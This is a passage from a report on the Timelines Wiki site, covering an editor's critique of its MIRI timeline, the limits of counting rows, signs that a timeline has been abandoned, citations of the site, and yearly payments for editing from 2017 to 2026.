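The same version seems to list one offer twice. In a row dated December 2021, MIRI offers $200,000 for a set of stories annotated with a narrator's thoughts, plus $1 million to make the set ten times larger. The same offer appears again in a row dated April 2022, which is below two rows from later that year.

This project, called Visible Thoughts, illustrates another of Naik's criticisms, that too many rows leave out what happened next. MIRI shut the project down in May 2024. The shutdown has its own row, but the rows announcing the project don't mention it, and Naik wanted it in both places. Rice's older row on the software project OpenCog does include a later event, its director's departure from his research post at MIRI in 2010.

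Naik also found a row whose main detail seemed arbitrary. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had a long conversation with MIRI's staff. The timeline's summary of it is about a planned panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition. Naik suspected that the writer chose the panel because it was the first of five points in MIRI's first answer.

Other gaps were harder to fill. Naik thought ChatGPT's success had helped push MIRI to change its focus around 2023, but the timeline didn't explain the change. It also covered MIRI's debate about leaving Berkeley only up to July 2021, when MIRI decided to stay for the time being. Naik had the impression that MIRI had since closed its offices and gone remote, but he wasn't sure there was a public source for this, which made it hard to add to a site meant to have a reference for each fact.

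He expected that he or another editor would do some of this later. The portal lists no payments for updating existing timelines in 2025 or in roughly the first seven months of 2026, so any later work on his December list was probably unpaid, or the portal hasn't been updated to include it.

### Why counting rows doesn't work

Counting events is not a reliable way to answer Naik's question in the reviews about MIRI's influence. The MIRI timeline lists "Has MIRI 'done more things' between 2010–2013 or between 2014–2017?" as an example of a question that readers can't settle from the page.

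According to Timelines Wiki, timeline writers usually read sources, follow references and add whatever has a date, so events that are easy to find and precisely dated are included more often. Writers may ask an expert what is missing, but they have no formal test of whether the timeline is representative.

Counting rows in the MIRI timeline would wrongly suggest that MIRI had nearly stopped holding workshops by 2018. The timeline has ten workshop rows for 2016, one per workshop, all citing the same source. It has only one workshop row for 2018, but that row covers eight workshops that MIRI and a partner organization held that year.

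Comparing row counts between two timelines is even less reliable. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, had published only a handful of reports and articles when its timeline was written, so the timeline includes all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles, with no obvious way to pick out the important ones, and its timeline left out publications altogether in the first round of work. Different writers may also have different standards. Rice created the timeline of libertarianism in the United States and Sanchez created the one on the environmentalist movement, so the timelines' lengths are a poor basis for comparing the two movements.

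Counting does work if a timeline includes everything. Rice's site has a timeline of publications by Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and the future. Its creator tried to list every nontrivial publication, which was feasible because the subject was small and well defined. A reader can use it to check whether Shulman published more in 2006–2010 or in 2011–2015. But an exhaustive list needs updating even more than a selective one, because its counts are reliable only up to the time of writing. Shulman has kept publishing, and the page may not include his newer work.

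The page has somewhat better evidence of MIRI's influence in a table of Google Scholar results. Mentions of the institute's current name rose from 29 in 2013, the year MIRI adopted it, to 128 in 2017, then stayed between 127 and 138 through 2020. This suggests that MIRI's presence in the academic literature had stopped growing. The table doesn't show how fast the rest of the field was growing, so it can't be used to tell whether MIRI was losing ground. Naik suggested another table, based on the annual reviews of AI safety organizations by a writer called Larks, but he knew the reviews ended in 2021. Both sources stop before the change of focus he wanted explained.

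### Telling a maintained timeline from an abandoned one

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* is about a nonprofit that studied ways to prevent future suffering. Rice wrote the initial version. The timeline's last event is a paper of February 20, 2018, and the latest access date in its references is five days later. The big picture table has column headings but no rows. The feedback section contains only "FIXME", and the sections on missing material and how to update the page are blank.

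The page was still online in this state when a copy was saved in June 2026. Judging by its contents, nobody had added an event in eight years.

Four of the 19 rows record domain registrations, which have exact dates and are easy to look up. This is a common sign of a first pass, when a writer has collected the convenient facts but not yet worked out the story. Unlike the MIRI page, this one has no notice of where its coverage ends, so a newcomer could easily think the institute ended in February 2018. One sentence at the top would prevent that and take much less work than an update.

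A page can have recent access dates even if nobody has recently updated its history. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* has charts of web searches and pageviews from April 2021, but its events stop in October 2017. Four of its rows contain only links, and its big picture section is empty. The portal lists $3,620 for graphs in 2021 and nothing for them in any other year since the site began. The MIRI page got a chart around the same time, so the charts were probably part of a campaign across many pages, and whoever added them didn't need to read the events.

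Maintenance notes also become outdated. The MIRI page's list of missing material still includes a suggestion to add the largest donations, though the timeline now has several of them. The list also still includes a question about the identity of Tyler Emerson, who ran MIRI for about five years.

The last period in the big picture is a better guide to whether someone has reviewed a timeline. In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the period "Late 2022 onward" covers ChatGPT, the competition it set off and the first AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so somebody must have returned to the page after that and thought about what had changed. The page also has the yearly highlights that Naik wanted copied for MIRI.

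### Who cites the site

Someone who cites a timeline has to decide which date to give. The EA Forum's entry on MIRI cites the site's MIRI timeline with the date June 30, 2017, and a note that it was updated on June 19, 2022. An editor also changed the author from Rice alone to "Rice, Issa et al.", which is fairer to later contributors. The update date can mislead, because according to the page's own notice, its focused coverage ended seven months earlier.

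Pablo Stafforini's website has a bibliography entry for Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). An editor called Pablo also worked on the EA Forum entry, and if he is the same person, the two citations are not independent. doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also cites the timeline, as its third reference, and appears to be a copy of Wikipedia's article. If the copy is faithful, Wikipedia's article has cited a site that took over some of the paid work Wikipedia's editors had objected to.

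All three citations are to the MIRI page, and two come from people close to effective altruism. They are little evidence of whether anyone uses the timelines of Tumblr or mobile telephony.

### Activity from 2017 to 2026

The portal gives the most complete yearly record of work on the site. It lists about $77,800 for work on Timelines Wiki through roughly August 2026, including new timelines, updates and programming. About a fifth of that went to updates.

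| Year | All paid work on the site | Updates to existing timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8,892 | $436 |
| 2018 | $14,485 | $510 |
| 2019 | $13,086 | $1,637 |
| 2020 | $8,056 | $3,652 |
| 2021 | $10,039 | $5,099 |
| 2022 | $5,438 | $312 |
| 2023 | $6,985 | $865 |
| 2024 | $7,462 | $3,586 |
| 2025 | $3,320 | $0 |
| 2026 (to about August) | $23 | $0 |

Spending on updates grew as the site got older and had more pages to maintain. In 2021 it was about half of total spending, though most of that year's update money apparently went to the graphs. It fell to almost nothing for the next two years, then rose again in 2024, when Hith was working on the MIRI page.

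Total spending rose in both 2023 and 2024, then fell by more than half in 2025. Naik was almost the only funder, but an outside source, the Future Fund Regranting Program, paid for $3,940 of tasks in 2023. Paid work on everything other than Timelines Wiki came to only about $3,400 that year, so at least $500 of the program's money must have gone to the site.

Sanchez earned all of the $2,770 paid for new timelines in 2025, and slightly more than that for data entry. Rice earned $550 for programming on the site, apparently in the second half of the year, since Contract work lists nothing for him there through June. In 2026 all of Sanchez's $985 was for data entry on Org Watch. The only payment for Timelines Wiki that year was $23 to Rice, which the portal lists under the creation of timelines.

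Payments are an imperfect measure of editing. Sanchez was still adding sources to the timeline of wikis in May 2025, a year with no payments for updates, and Naik's reviews don't appear as paid work. The portal's dates can also be later than the work itself. The figures show that paid writing had almost stopped by 2026, but volunteers or Naik himself may still have been editing.

Edit counts exist for only part of the period. MediaWiki numbers saved changes in sequence across a wiki, and a change to Sanchez's planning page on Timelines Wiki from about mid-2019 is numbered just above 33,000. That suggests well over a thousand changes a month since the launch, although moving old pages to the site may have inflated the number. A copy of that change saved in April 2024 also displays "62,734 edits", apparently one account's total when the copy was saved.

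Even a complete count of edits would be a poor measure of how much each person wrote. Rice prefers to write on his own computer and upload the results in bulk, so weeks of his work can appear in a page's history as a single edit.
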